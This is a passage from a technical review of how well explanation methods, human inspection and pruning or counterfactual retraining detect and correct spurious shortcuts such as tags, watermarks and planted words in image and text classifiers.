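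The evidence on blur is clearer in one respect. For bone age, the known-artifact scores were only 0.13 to 0.21, so the maps did not identify the blurred background even when it was in the picture. (Another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, so these figures need some caution.)

### Concepts and influential training examples

TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept that the investigator supplies, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts. It struggled with blur even then. Adebayo and colleagues also tested parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. A statistical test found no significant difference between the faulty and clean models' scores for these concepts. An investigator who tested only sensible medical concepts would therefore have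 had no sign of the tag. (The test can't prove that the scores were the same, only that it found no difference.)

A method called ACE proposes concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments, so the inspector might not have to guess them. But the segmentation separated the tag from the rest of the picture in only 25% of the examples tested, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction, also depended on the choice of picture. For a tagged test picture, the faulty model's most influential training pictures more often had tags. They also came from the correct class more often than for a clean model. An inspector might take this as a sign that the model is sound, even though those examples have the tag in common.

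### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess the dog-breed models. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible artifacts and told the other, the blinded group, nothing about them. Participants saw the model's predictions, in most conditions with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

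| Explanation | Clean model, blinded | Clean model, told | Faulty model, blinded | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No method led the blinded participants to reject the faulty model conclusively. Among participants who knew about possible artifacts, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2.

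Blinded participants without an explanation gave the faulty model a 4, and those with any of the three explanations gave it a 3. Adebayo and colleagues mark all three results as statistically significant. The explanations therefore seem to have made people less willing to recommend the faulty model, but the typical participant did not advise against using it, since 3 is the middle of the scale.

For influential examples, the lower rating may reflect general doubt, because blinded participants also gave the clean model a median rating of 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they rated the clean model one point higher than the faulty one, so they may have noticed something. The medians don't show whether they saw the artifact or found the explanations confusing. The researchers also asked participants for their reasons, and a count of how many named the artifact would have been more direct evidence.

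The wolf and husky experiment made a similar count, with a much more favourable result. One reason is that its pictures were easier. Another may be that people do better when asked how a model decides than when asked only for an overall recommendation.

### Training a classifier to read the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, 2022) reply that explanations may contain evidence of a fault that people can't see. They replace the human inspector with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model is faulty or clean. The classifier's accuracy is the *explainer divergence score*. A score of 50% is chance for every type of explanation, so scores for heatmaps, influential examples and concepts can be compared.

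The score has a basis in information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{faulty}}, P_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions of explanations are. If faulty and clean models produce the same distribution, the divergence is 0 and the loss is 1 bit, the loss from guessing. If the distributions never overlap, the divergence is 1 and the loss is 0. Cardozo and colleagues use accuracy instead of loss because real classifiers often fall short of the ideal.

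They trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models for each artifact, on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The artifacts were a small square in a corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 faulty and 70 clean models and was tested on the remaining 60. Each group contained many models with different starting weights, so the classifier had to detect a difference larger than the ordinary variation between models, a comparison the SSIM scores lack.

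The table gives the accuracy for heatmaps made with integrated gradients. "Unrelated pictures" lack the artifact and belong to a class that the artifact doesn't mark.

| Artifact | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, unrelated pictures | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

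Influential examples did somewhat better than heatmaps on dSprites (79.5% to 88.7%) but worse on 3dshapes. Concept extraction ranged from 56.9% to 74.4% and was usually the weakest method.

Cardozo and colleagues also tested the SSIM measure on artificial heatmaps. The unknown-artifact score was 0.991 for ideal heatmaps, which highlighted the stripe for the faulty model and the shape for the clean one, and 0.996 for pure noise. The measure therefore barely distinguished a perfect explanation from a useless one, whereas the classifier's accuracy was 82.3% for the ideal heatmaps and 51.2% for noise. The high score for noise conflicts with an earlier result from Adebayo and colleagues, who found almost no similarity between two random images. Scaling is one possible reason, since the SSIM formula approaches 1 for any two images whose values are tiny compared with its constants.

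These results show that the explanations differed, but an inspector couldn't easily use the difference. The classifier needed 70 models known to have a particular fault and 70 known to lack it. An inspector usually has one model and doesn't know which group it belongs to. Training clean models for comparison would require data without the artifact, and training faulty ones would require knowing which artifact to plant.

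The artifact was unknown only in a limited sense, because Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each artifact on heatmaps from models with that fault. A more relevant test would be to train a classifier on heatmaps from models that rely on squares and stripes, then check whether it detects models that rely on noise.

The perfect accuracy on unrelated pictures is also hard to interpret. Cardozo and colleagues say that humans would see no obvious signal in these heatmaps, and suggest that an artifact can change how a model processes unrelated classes. But the faulty and clean models learned from different data, and the classifier may have recognised some harmless side effect of that difference rather than the artifact. The researchers report that their scores were robust to changes in architecture and optimisation, which makes some explanations of this kind less likely.

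### False alarms

In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, the clean models' maps often marked the tag too. On dogs, the clean model's gradient maps had a similarity (SSIM) of 0.76 to an ideal map that marks only the tag, compared with 0.71 for the faulty model's maps. Part of this may be due to how SSIM measures similarity, because the ideal map is blank outside the tag and any mostly blank map will resemble it.

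Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured false alarms without SSIM. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 pictures. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. The table shows how well each network separated dogs from cats on each kind of test set, as the area under the curve in per cent.

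| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: on half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row clearly used the watermark as a shortcut, since their performance dropped when it stopped predicting the class. A useful attribution map should distinguish them from the networks in the middle row, which did not use it that way.

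Clark and colleagues divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. For all five attribution methods, this ratio was around 1 on pictures without a watermark and around 2 on pictures with one, whichever version the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network had learned from the biased or the balanced version explained only 2% to 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network.

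So a bright watermark on one of these maps is poor evidence of a shortcut. The maps showed the watermark as even more important for networks that had never seen one than for the others. The unfamiliar watermark did affect those networks' answers, and their average score fell from 89.8 to 84.7 when it appeared mostly on dogs (bottom row of the table). The maps correctly showed that the watermark mattered to the output, but an inspector would have been wrong to infer that the networks had learned it as a clue.

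The researchers also took the absolute value of every score, which removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class. A watermark that consistently counts towards "dog" might look different in a signed map from one that merely disturbs the network. The experiment doesn't rule this out, and it used only one type of network.

Clark and colleagues suggest that inspection's famous successes, including the horse tag, may have depended more on how visible the artifact was than on what the model had learned. Visibility alone can't explain the horse result, because the same tag was bright on the Fisher vector model's map but not on the deep network's, and pasting it onto a car changed the Fisher vector model's answer. The new results make this kind of test more important, because without it an inspector can't tell whether the model uses a shortcut or the image just contains a conspicuous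 shape.

### Maps that look right

A map can also mislead by highlighting the object. In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021) added a ball to every cat picture in a cat-and-dog dataset. One network trained on these pictures was 99% accurate with the balls and 74% accurate without them. The researchers measured the share of each map's total importance that fell on the cat, the dog or the ball.

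In the biased networks, the share on the cat fell from 0.7–0.9 to 0.2–0.5, and the share on the ball rose from at most 0.1 to as much as 0.8. In a second test, apples always appeared in front of an apple tree. The share on the apple fell by about 50 percentage points in one of the two network designs, so the measure also works for an artifact spread across the background.

The dog pictures had no artifact, but their maps still highlighted the dog. To test whether the networks used these regions, Schaaf and colleagues replaced the most important parts of each picture with random values, one small region at a time. With integrated gradients, the average drop for the 99% accurate network was 0.72 on cats and 0.00 on dogs, probably because this network detected balls and classified pictures without one as dogs. No part of the dog was evidence for that classification, but an inspector who saw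 only the dog maps would have thought the network recognised dogs.

The clean networks showed the reverse pattern, with larger drops on dogs than on cats. Even without a planted artifact, a two-class model can apparently rely mainly on the features of one class. An inspector then learns little from a map that looks convincing for the other class. Schaaf and colleagues recommend using several measures together, partly because their measures sometimes gave conflicting results for the same attribution method.

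An inspector who doesn't suspect the ball won't know to outline it, but could outline the cat and notice how little of the importance falls on it. This requires outlines of the objects and some idea of what share of the importance they normally receive. Schaaf and colleagues had unbiased networks for comparison, which an inspector may also lack.

### Planted words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on text classifiers. They invented words that didn't occur in the data, inserted them into copies of real texts, and set each copy's label according to the inserted words. In the simplest case, one word determined the label. In another, a word determined the label only if a second word was also present. In the last, the order of two words determined the label.

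Models trained on the data with planted words were nearly 100% accurate on test texts whose labels depended only on those words, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which confirmed that the planted words were responsible. The researchers then measured what share of the planted words appeared at the top of each attribution ranking. The table gives the results for IMDB film reviews. LSTM is an older type of text network, and BERT is the pretrained model used in the influence-function tests.

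| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: word order | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
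| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The methods in the top two rows use the same gradients. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, and the two methods differ only in how they turn that list into one score. Taking the list's overall size worked very well for BERT, while averaging its entries, which lets positive and negative ones cancel, worked badly. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged the entries, got poor results with single planted words in another set of reviews.

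Gradient times input found every single-word shortcut in the LSTM but only 35% of the words when the shortcut depended on context, though these figures come from a single training run. Someone who chose a method because it had found simple artifacts could therefore miss a slightly more complicated one. An investigator can use the protocol to partly reduce this risk by planting several kinds of artifact in copies of the training data before inspecting a model, then seeing which method finds them. This helps only if the real artifact resembles one of those planted.

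Every test text contained the shortcut, and the researchers knew which words to look for. A perfect score in the table means only that the right words were at the top of the list, and a person might still not have recognised them as a problem. Invented words would stand out, but an ordinary word such as "not" might look like a reasonable basis for a prediction.

### Later studies

Most later studies with people have not tested whether they can find an artifact they weren't told about. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether attribution maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. These ratings can show which maps people find satisfying, but a satisfying map of a faulty model may make the fault harder to notice.

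*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a small study in which people marked concepts as spurious or not, so they knew from the task that some might be spurious. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), a radiologist found confounders such as catheters in synthetic chest X-rays generated to explain a model. Three radiologists then found the same confounders in a large proportion of the real X-rays. The researchers had asked the radiologists to look for confounders, so their success is closer to that of the informed participants in the 2022 study. It suggests that experts can recognise artifacts when they know to look for them.

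An experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) included the comparison groups that the wolf and husky study lacked. Some participants learned about a classifier from pictures with explanations, some from pictures alone, and some from pictures with control maps, which highlighted eye-catching areas without using the classifier. People who saw the control maps predicted the classifier's answers less accurately than people who saw no explanation. This is worrying because Clark and colleagues found that real attribution maps can closely resemble maps made without a model.

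A benchmark in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also supports the 2022 warning about choosing inputs. Researchers planted a patch in training pictures and then examined a misclassified test picture. Grad-CAM, a widely used attribution method, couldn't highlight the patch because the test picture didn't contain it, but maps of the influential training pictures highlighted it. Mapping training pictures is promising for an inspector who has the training data, though the experiment didn't test whether people who knew nothing about the patch would notice it.

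None of these studies repeats the blinded comparison, so the 2022 result still stands, but it rests on one experiment with dog pictures and three types of explanation. It best supports the claim that explanations don't reliably lead uninformed people to reject a faulty model. The SSIM scores add little support. A better test would give blinded participants either a faulty or a clean model, vary whether the pictures contain the artifact, and count how many people name it.

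## When the data that would show the artifact is missing

An inspector could notice the horse tag because only about a fifth of the horse pictures had one. The *audit set*, the samples available to the inspector, is often less helpful. It may lack the artifact, contain it too rarely, or contain it in every sample of a class. If the training data is private, the inspector may not know which of these problems applies.

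### How each method fails

Suppose a hospital buys a pneumonia model that learned to rely on a metal token in another hospital's scans. The buyer's own scans don't contain the token, so the model may look sound on all of them. An artifact can also be present but rare. In ISIC 2019, a collection of skin images, coloured patches appear in only 1.5% of the training images of melanocytic nevi (common moles) (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023, *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*).

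The opposite problem occurs when every picture of a class contains the artifact. If every horse picture had a tag and no other picture did, the horse and the tag would predict the label equally well, and there would be no picture of an untagged horse for comparison. The table shows how each problem affects the main methods.

| Method | Audit set lacks the artifact | Artifact is rare | Every sample of one class has it | Training data is private |
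|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | Nothing to mark | Most maps don't show it | Can mark it | Usable on other data |
| SpRAy | No cluster | Too few maps for a cluster | Class doesn't split | Usable on other data |
| Ranking images by a unit | Top images show something else | Works if the collection is large enough | Average contributions can reveal it, principal components can't | Usable on other data |
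| Slice discovery | No mistakes to group | Few mistakes to group | Works only if other classes also contain it | Usable on other data |
| Word counts | Nothing to count | Weak evidence | Strong evidence | Can't check the training texts |
| Influence functions | May still retrieve training examples that have it | May still retrieve them | Can retrieve them | Unusable |

When every sample of a class has the artifact, attribution maps and word counts can still reveal it, but the inspector must already know that it is the wrong feature to use, because nothing in the data shows this. Editing the images also still works, because cutting out the artifact creates the missing examples of the class without it.

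Private training data rules out influence functions, and users of the other methods must find a substitute audit set. The substitute can lead to wrong findings as well as missed ones. Bykov and colleagues give an example from CLIP, whose training data is undisclosed. A synthetic image that strongly activates one unit in CLIP's last convolutional layer suggests that the unit detects *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no pictures related to the films, so the ImageNet pictures that activate the unit most show other things, and an inspector who had only those pictures would misname the unit.

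### How many samples an inspector needs

If a fraction $p$ of images contain an artifact, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen images include no example of it is $(1-p)^n$. If 1% of images contain the artifact, the chance that 100 randomly chosen images include no example is 0.37.

The inspector also has to notice the example. If the inspector notices a share $d$ of the examples seen, the chance of missing them all is

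$$P(\text{miss}) = (1 - pd)^n .$$

The table shows how many images an inspector needs for a 95% chance of noticing at least one example.

| Share of images with the artifact | Inspector notices every example | Inspector notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

An inspector who never overlooks a coloured patch would need 199 pictures of moles. These figures assume that one example is enough. If the inspector needs three examples before suspecting a pattern, a prevalence of 1% requires about 630 images. Clustering needs even more images, because at that prevalence 500 maps would include only five with the artifact on average, too few for SpRAy to separate.

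The formula also assumes that each example gives the inspector an independent chance to notice the artifact. This is reasonable for a faint tag that an inspector might overlook, but less so for a medical cue that the inspector doesn't know is irrelevant, because someone who accepts the first example will probably accept the hundredth. If half of all inspectors would never recognise a cue as a problem, the chance that a randomly chosen inspector misses it is at least 50%, however many images they see.

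By the same formula, if an inspector finds nothing in $n$ images, the artifact's prevalence is below about $3/(nd)$ with 95% confidence. For 300 images and perfect attention ($d = 1$), this limit is 1%. It applies only to the source of those images, so the hospital's own scans can show that the token is rare in that hospital, but not that it is rare elsewhere.

If no input in the source contains the artifact, a larger sample from that source doesn't help, because the chance of missing the artifact is $(1-0)^n = 1$ for every $n$. Researchers have proposed at least three other responses: removing the parts of the model that it doesn't use on the audit set, generating the missing samples, and examining the model's units without real data.

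### Removing what the audit set never used

Linhardt and colleagues consider a user who receives a model from someone else, has a small set of samples without the artifact, and approves of both the model's predictions on them and the explanations. Their method, *explanation-guided exposure minimization* (EGEM), weakens the model's response to anything it didn't need for the approved samples, without trying to find the artifact.

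If $\mathcal{R}(x,\theta)$ is the explanation of the prediction for sample $x$, and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the original parameters, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\mathcal{R}(x,\theta)-\mathcal{R}(x,\theta_{\text{old}})\big\|^2 + \Omega_x(\theta)\Big].$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the audit set. The first term keeps the approved explanations unchanged. The second term, $\Omega_x$, penalises the model's sensitivity to changes in the input, including changes that never occur in the audit set.

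This is too difficult to solve for a whole network, so the researchers work on one layer at a time. In layer-wise relevance propagation, the relevance that neuron $i$ receives from neuron $k$ in the next layer has the form $a_i w_{ik} d_k$. Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection, and $d_k$ collects the remaining factors. Treating $d_k$ as fixed, they solve

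$$\min_w \sum_{i,k} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(a_i w_{ik} d_k - a_i w_{ik}^{\text{old}} d_k\big)^2 + \lambda\,\big(w_{ik} d_k\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty doesn't contain $a_i$, so it applies even to a neuron that is never active in the audit set. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_{ik}$ to zero gives

$$w_{ik} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2 d_k^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2 d_k^2] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[d_k^2]}\; w_{ik}^{\text{old}} .$$

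If $a_i$ and $d_k$ are independent, $d_k$ cancels, and the method simply multiplies each neuron's activation by

$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}.$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1$. A neuron that detects hooves and has an activation of 3 on every audit picture gets a factor of 9/10, so it keeps most of its effect. A neuron that detects tags and is inactive on every audit picture gets a factor of 0, so a tag can no longer affect the prediction through it.

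If a neuron has an activation of 3 on 1% of the audit pictures and 0 on the rest, its factor is 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08. The rule would suppress a rare tag that the inspector had overlooked, so it is useful for rare artifacts as well as absent ones. But it would suppress a rare symptom of a disease just as strongly, because it uses only how often and how strongly a neuron is active.

A single neuron may also respond to both horses and tags. *PCA-EGEM* therefore applies the same rule to principal components, the directions in which the activations vary across the audit set. Suppose horses always activate two neurons equally, while a tag raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons are active on the audit pictures, so EGEM would keep both. But the difference between them is always zero on those pictures, so PCA-EGEM removes it and the tag loses its effect. If the tag raised only the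 first neuron, part of its effect would lie in the direction in which horses activate the neurons, and that part would remain.

### How well the pruning works

Linhardt and colleagues tested the methods on models with known artifacts. In one set of handwritten digits, 70% of the training images of 8s had a small mark in a corner. The other tests used the coloured patches on moles and two artifacts in ImageNet: a watermark with a web address on cartons and a grey frame around mountain bikes. The researchers supplied up to 700 samples per class without the artifact, then compared accuracy on ordinary test images with accuracy on the same images after adding the artifact to every class.

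On the digits, the original model lost about 30% of its accuracy when the mark was present. EGEM and PCA-EGEM almost eliminated this loss, but so did simpler corrections, such as retraining on the clean samples. On the skin images, PCA-EGEM was the only method that raised accuracy on images with patches by more than 10 percentage points, and it didn't reduce accuracy on clean images. Retraining raised accuracy on clean images but hardly changed it on images with patches, so retraining on a small dataset that lacks a feature doesn't necessarily stop a model from using that feature.

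On ImageNet, PCA-EGEM was the most robust method in two of the three tests on cartons, and retraining was the most robust in the third. For the mountain bikes, no method improved accuracy on pictures with the frame. The frame affected the original model only slightly, so the methods' damage to useful features may have outweighed their benefit.

They also tested PCA-EGEM on a language model that classified film reviews. They added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to 25% of the positive training reviews, then pruned the model using 2,000 reviews.

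| Test reviews | Original model | After PCA-EGEM |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Sentence added to every review | 50.0% | 88.8% |

Here the method removed nearly all of the artifact's effect, but performance on ordinary reviews fell by 2.3 points. The sentence worked as an artifact partly because the model splits "unrefined" into pieces, one of which is "fine". When the researchers left "unrefined" out of the sentence, the model didn't learn the shortcut.

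In another experiment with digits, they tried artifacts that are hard to see on an attribution map, including blur and a colour shift. EGEM reduced accuracy in these cases, but PCA-EGEM worked well. To find out why, they measured how widely each artifact changed a layer's activations. If $\Delta a$ lists the changes, their measure is

$$\frac{\|\Delta a\|_2}{\|\Delta a\|_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \Delta a_i^2}}{\sum_i |\Delta a_i|}.$$

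This measure equals 1 if only one neuron changes and 0.1 if 100 neurons change equally. It was highest for artifacts confined to one part of the image, so most of their effect was on a few neurons. The effects of the other artifacts were spread over more neurons, which is probably why pruning neurons separately failed.

### What pruning costs and what it still requires

The audit set contains no artifact, so the user must choose how strongly to prune without being able to measure the benefit. Linhardt and colleagues choose the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on held-out clean samples by no more than a set amount. They used 5% in the main experiments and recommend 1% to 5%. They base this recommendation on experiments where they could add the artifact and see the result, so a different artifact might need a different setting.

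The audit set also has to cover the features the model legitimately needs. With as few as 25 samples per class, pruning still made most models more robust, but accuracy on clean images tended to fall because some useful features hadn't appeared in the sample. More samples usually helped, but in two of the six tests they made the results worse, possibly because more varied samples activated more neurons and so led to weaker or less suitable pruning.

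In a test on celebrity photographs, researchers trained a classifier to recognise blond hair, then selected 200 correctly classified pictures from each class whose explanations focused on the hair. The original model treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. PCA-EGEM made this effect much weaker, and the model then recognised more of the blond men and more of the blond people wearing neckties.

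But it found fewer among people wearing hats and in blurry pictures. Hair is hard to see in these pictures, so the model had relied on weaker clues, which pruning removed. Whether this makes the model worse depends on the task. A user might prefer the lower score if the clues were stereotypes about who has blond hair, but if they were visible eyebrows, the model lost legitimate evidence.

EGEM doesn't require artifact labels or the original training data. The user still needs correctly classified samples from every class and has to judge that the model's reasons for those predictions are acceptable. EGEM preserves whatever features the model uses on these samples, so if every horse picture in the audit set has a tag and the user doesn't object, the pruned model will keep relying on tags.

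Linhardt and colleagues suggest comparing the original and pruned models after deployment and inspecting pictures on which the two models disagree, since these may contain features missing from the audit set. In the blond-hair test, the researchers noticed the collars only when they compared explanations from the two models on new pictures.

### Generating the missing samples

Pruning can't separate a horse from a tag if the two always appear together. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), the method in which a teacher judges altered pictures, can create the missing combinations. Bender and colleagues use a generator to alter every training picture. They add the altered pictures that the teacher rejects to the training data with their original labels, retrain the classifier, and repeat.

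Suppose every smiling face has a bold watermark and every unsmiling face has a faint one. If the classifier relies on the watermark, the generator can change its answer for an unsmiling face by making the watermark bolder. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the picture becomes an example the data lacked, an unsmiling face with a bold watermark. Retraining on many such pictures makes the watermark a less reliable clue, so the classifier has to use the mouth.

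The classifier's weaknesses therefore determine which samples the method generates, which is more efficient than altering pictures at random. The altered pictures can also reveal an artifact to an inspector. When the researchers asked for changes from "not blond" to "blond", the first pictures added makeup, and the hair colour changed only after correction.

To decide when to stop correcting the classifier, Bender and colleagues use *feedback accuracy*, the share of altered validation pictures in which the teacher finds that the relevant feature has changed. If that share rises from 30 of 100 pictures before correction to 90 afterwards, the classifier has probably started to use the intended feature. Ordinary validation accuracy can't show when to stop, because the validation set usually has the same artifact as the training set.

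Their October 2025 paper tests the method on Squares, faces, tissue images and follicles, the same kinds of data Delzer and Bender used to test SpRAy. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over the four combinations of class and artifact. DiffAug adds generated variations of the pictures without using the classifier or a teacher.

| Data set | Before correction | DiffAug | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
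|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 71.9 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD was best on every data set except Camelyon17, and it was also the most consistently effective method in Delzer and Bender's comparison. It still worked on Squares and Smiling when the artifact matched the class perfectly, which left two of the four combinations of artifact and class with no samples. DFR and RR-ClArC can't run then, because they need examples of each combination.

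### What the teacher and the generator must know

When the correlation is perfect, the training data can't show whether the label means "smiling" or "bold watermark". CFKD gets this information from the teacher, which in most of the experiments was an "oracle" model trained on data without the artificial correlation. The oracle gave CFKD an advantage, though Bender and colleagues say that CFKD was at a disadvantage in the comparison because the other correction methods received perfect group labels. An investigator who had such an oracle could use it in place of the faulty model.

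CFKD improved models even when their training data had no planted correlation. The researchers attribute some of this gain to other, unknown artifacts, but the oracle, a teacher trained on more data, may also have improved the classifier's general knowledge of the task.

The case for using a person instead rests on a test with Squares. A human teacher and software that checked whether the altered pixels were in the relevant region both improved the classifier, though the oracle did best. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance, so the improvement came from the teacher's judgements and not just from the extra pictures. But telling a bright square from a dark one is easy, and the experiment used a weaker correlation than the main tests. The test also doesn't show how reliably a pathologist could judge thousands of altered tissue images, where the generator might produce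 cells that look neither healthy nor cancerous.

The generator matters as much as the teacher. With the researchers' preferred generator, CFKD raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 55.3% to 78.7%. Of three other generators, one left accuracy at 55.3% and two lowered it, to 50.8% and 48.4%. Some generators fail to change the classifier's prediction, and some tend to change few pixels, so they may never alter a whole background.

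The generator must also be able to draw the artifact. In the test with a perfect correlation, all the smiling faces and none of the unsmiling ones had bold watermarks, so the data contained examples to learn from. A generator trained on data without bold watermarks would be unlikely to produce one. CFKD is therefore better suited to an artifact that is always present in one class than to one missing from the whole audit set.

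### Comparing units through synthetic inputs

DORA, which Bykov and colleagues designed for models whose training data is unavailable, starts with the units inside the model. It tries to find units that have learned something unusual for the task, such as a detector of Chinese characters in a network that should recognise objects. The first step is to choose a layer and generate inputs that strongly activate each of its units. For unit $i$ with activation $f_i$, the ideal synthetic input is

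$$\tilde{s}^{\,i} = \arg\max_{s}\, f_i(s).$$

The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image to increase the activation. It shifts, rotates or rescales the image between steps, which discourages meaningless fine patterns. Different starting points can lead to different images, so DORA generates several for each unit.

The next step is to measure how the units respond to each other's images. Let $\mu_j^i$ be the average activation of unit $j$ on the images made for unit $i$. For a pair of units, the *representation activation vectors* are

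$$r_{ij} = \begin{pmatrix}\mu_i^i\\ \mu_j^i\end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_{ji} = \begin{pmatrix}\mu_i^j\\ \mu_j^j\end{pmatrix},$$

and the *extreme-activation distance* depends on the angle between them:

$$d(f_i, f_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})}.$$

Suppose a husky unit has an activation of 10 on its own images and 8 on a malamute unit's images, while the malamute unit has 8 on the husky images and 10 on its own. The vectors (10, 8) and (8, 10) are nearly parallel, so the distance is only 0.11. If the husky unit is compared with an aircraft carrier unit instead, and neither responds to the other's images, the vectors are (10, 0) and (0, 10) and the distance is 0.71. A second version of the distance uses the responses of every unit in the layer instead of just two.

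Finally, an outlier-detection algorithm flags units that are unusually far from the others. One algorithm that Bykov and colleagues use, the *local outlier factor*, compares the density of units around each unit with the density around its neighbours. They hypothesise that the outliers include units that have learned artifacts. A person then looks at the images for each outlier to work out what it detects.

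### What DORA found

Bykov and colleagues first checked whether the distances resemble human ideas of similarity by comparing the distances between a network's output units with four measures of how closely the class names are related. Across eight ImageNet networks, the average correlation was 0.35 for the pairwise synthetic distance and 0.40 for the version that uses the whole layer. With real images, these rose to 0.45 and 0.50, and an ordinary correlation between the units' activations reached 0.43. The synthetic distances therefore contain useful information, but they match the class-name measures less closely than distances based on real images do.

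Next, they trained a network on 200 classes of everyday pictures and 10 classes of handwritten digits, then tested whether outlier detection could pick out the ten digit units. They used five detection algorithms and measured the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. With the pairwise synthetic distance, the AUC averaged 0.89 and ranged from 0.76 to 1.00 across the algorithms. With the whole-layer version, it averaged 0.76.

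The most useful finds came from networks already in wide use. In ResNet18, DORA led to a cluster of seven units that respond to Chinese characters. Adding random strings of characters to ordinary photographs made the units respond more strongly, which confirmed this. The network often classified the units' synthetic images as "carton", "apron" or "broom". SpRAy had found Chinese watermarks on cartons by clustering maps of real pictures, so the two methods' findings support each other.

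In another network, DenseNet121, DORA found one unit that responded to Chinese characters and another that responded to Latin text. The first still responded to Chinese characters after the network was trained further on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. A hospital that inspected only X-rays would have little chance of finding this unit, because that requires images with Chinese text. An artifact detector can therefore remain after retraining for a new task, though this result doesn't show that it affects any diagnosis.

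These checks used real pictures. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic images alone may not be enough to understand why a unit is an outlier. DORA can therefore propose candidates without data, but an investigator may still need real pictures to understand them. A person also has to decide whether a text detector is a problem, as it would be in a network that recognises cartons but not in one that reads signs.

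### Whether an artifact's unit looks unusual

DORA can find an artifact only if some unit detects it and that unit differs from most others. The digit experiment tests the second condition only in an easy case, because white digits on a black background look very different from everyday photographs. It shows that DORA can detect such a difference. But the digit units had learned legitimate classes, so the result doesn't show that units for artifacts tend to be outliers.

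The opposite error also occurs, because a unit can be unusual without detecting an artifact. Among 2,048 units in a layer of CLIP, DORA marked six as outliers. The most extreme one responded to white images and backgrounds. The researchers couldn't conclude that the other five were undesirable, since they seemed to detect rare but natural things. Six candidates are quick to check, so these false alarms waste little time. But the researchers found a more worrying group of five units, which respond to pornographic images, by examining clusters on a map of the layer rather than through the outlier step.

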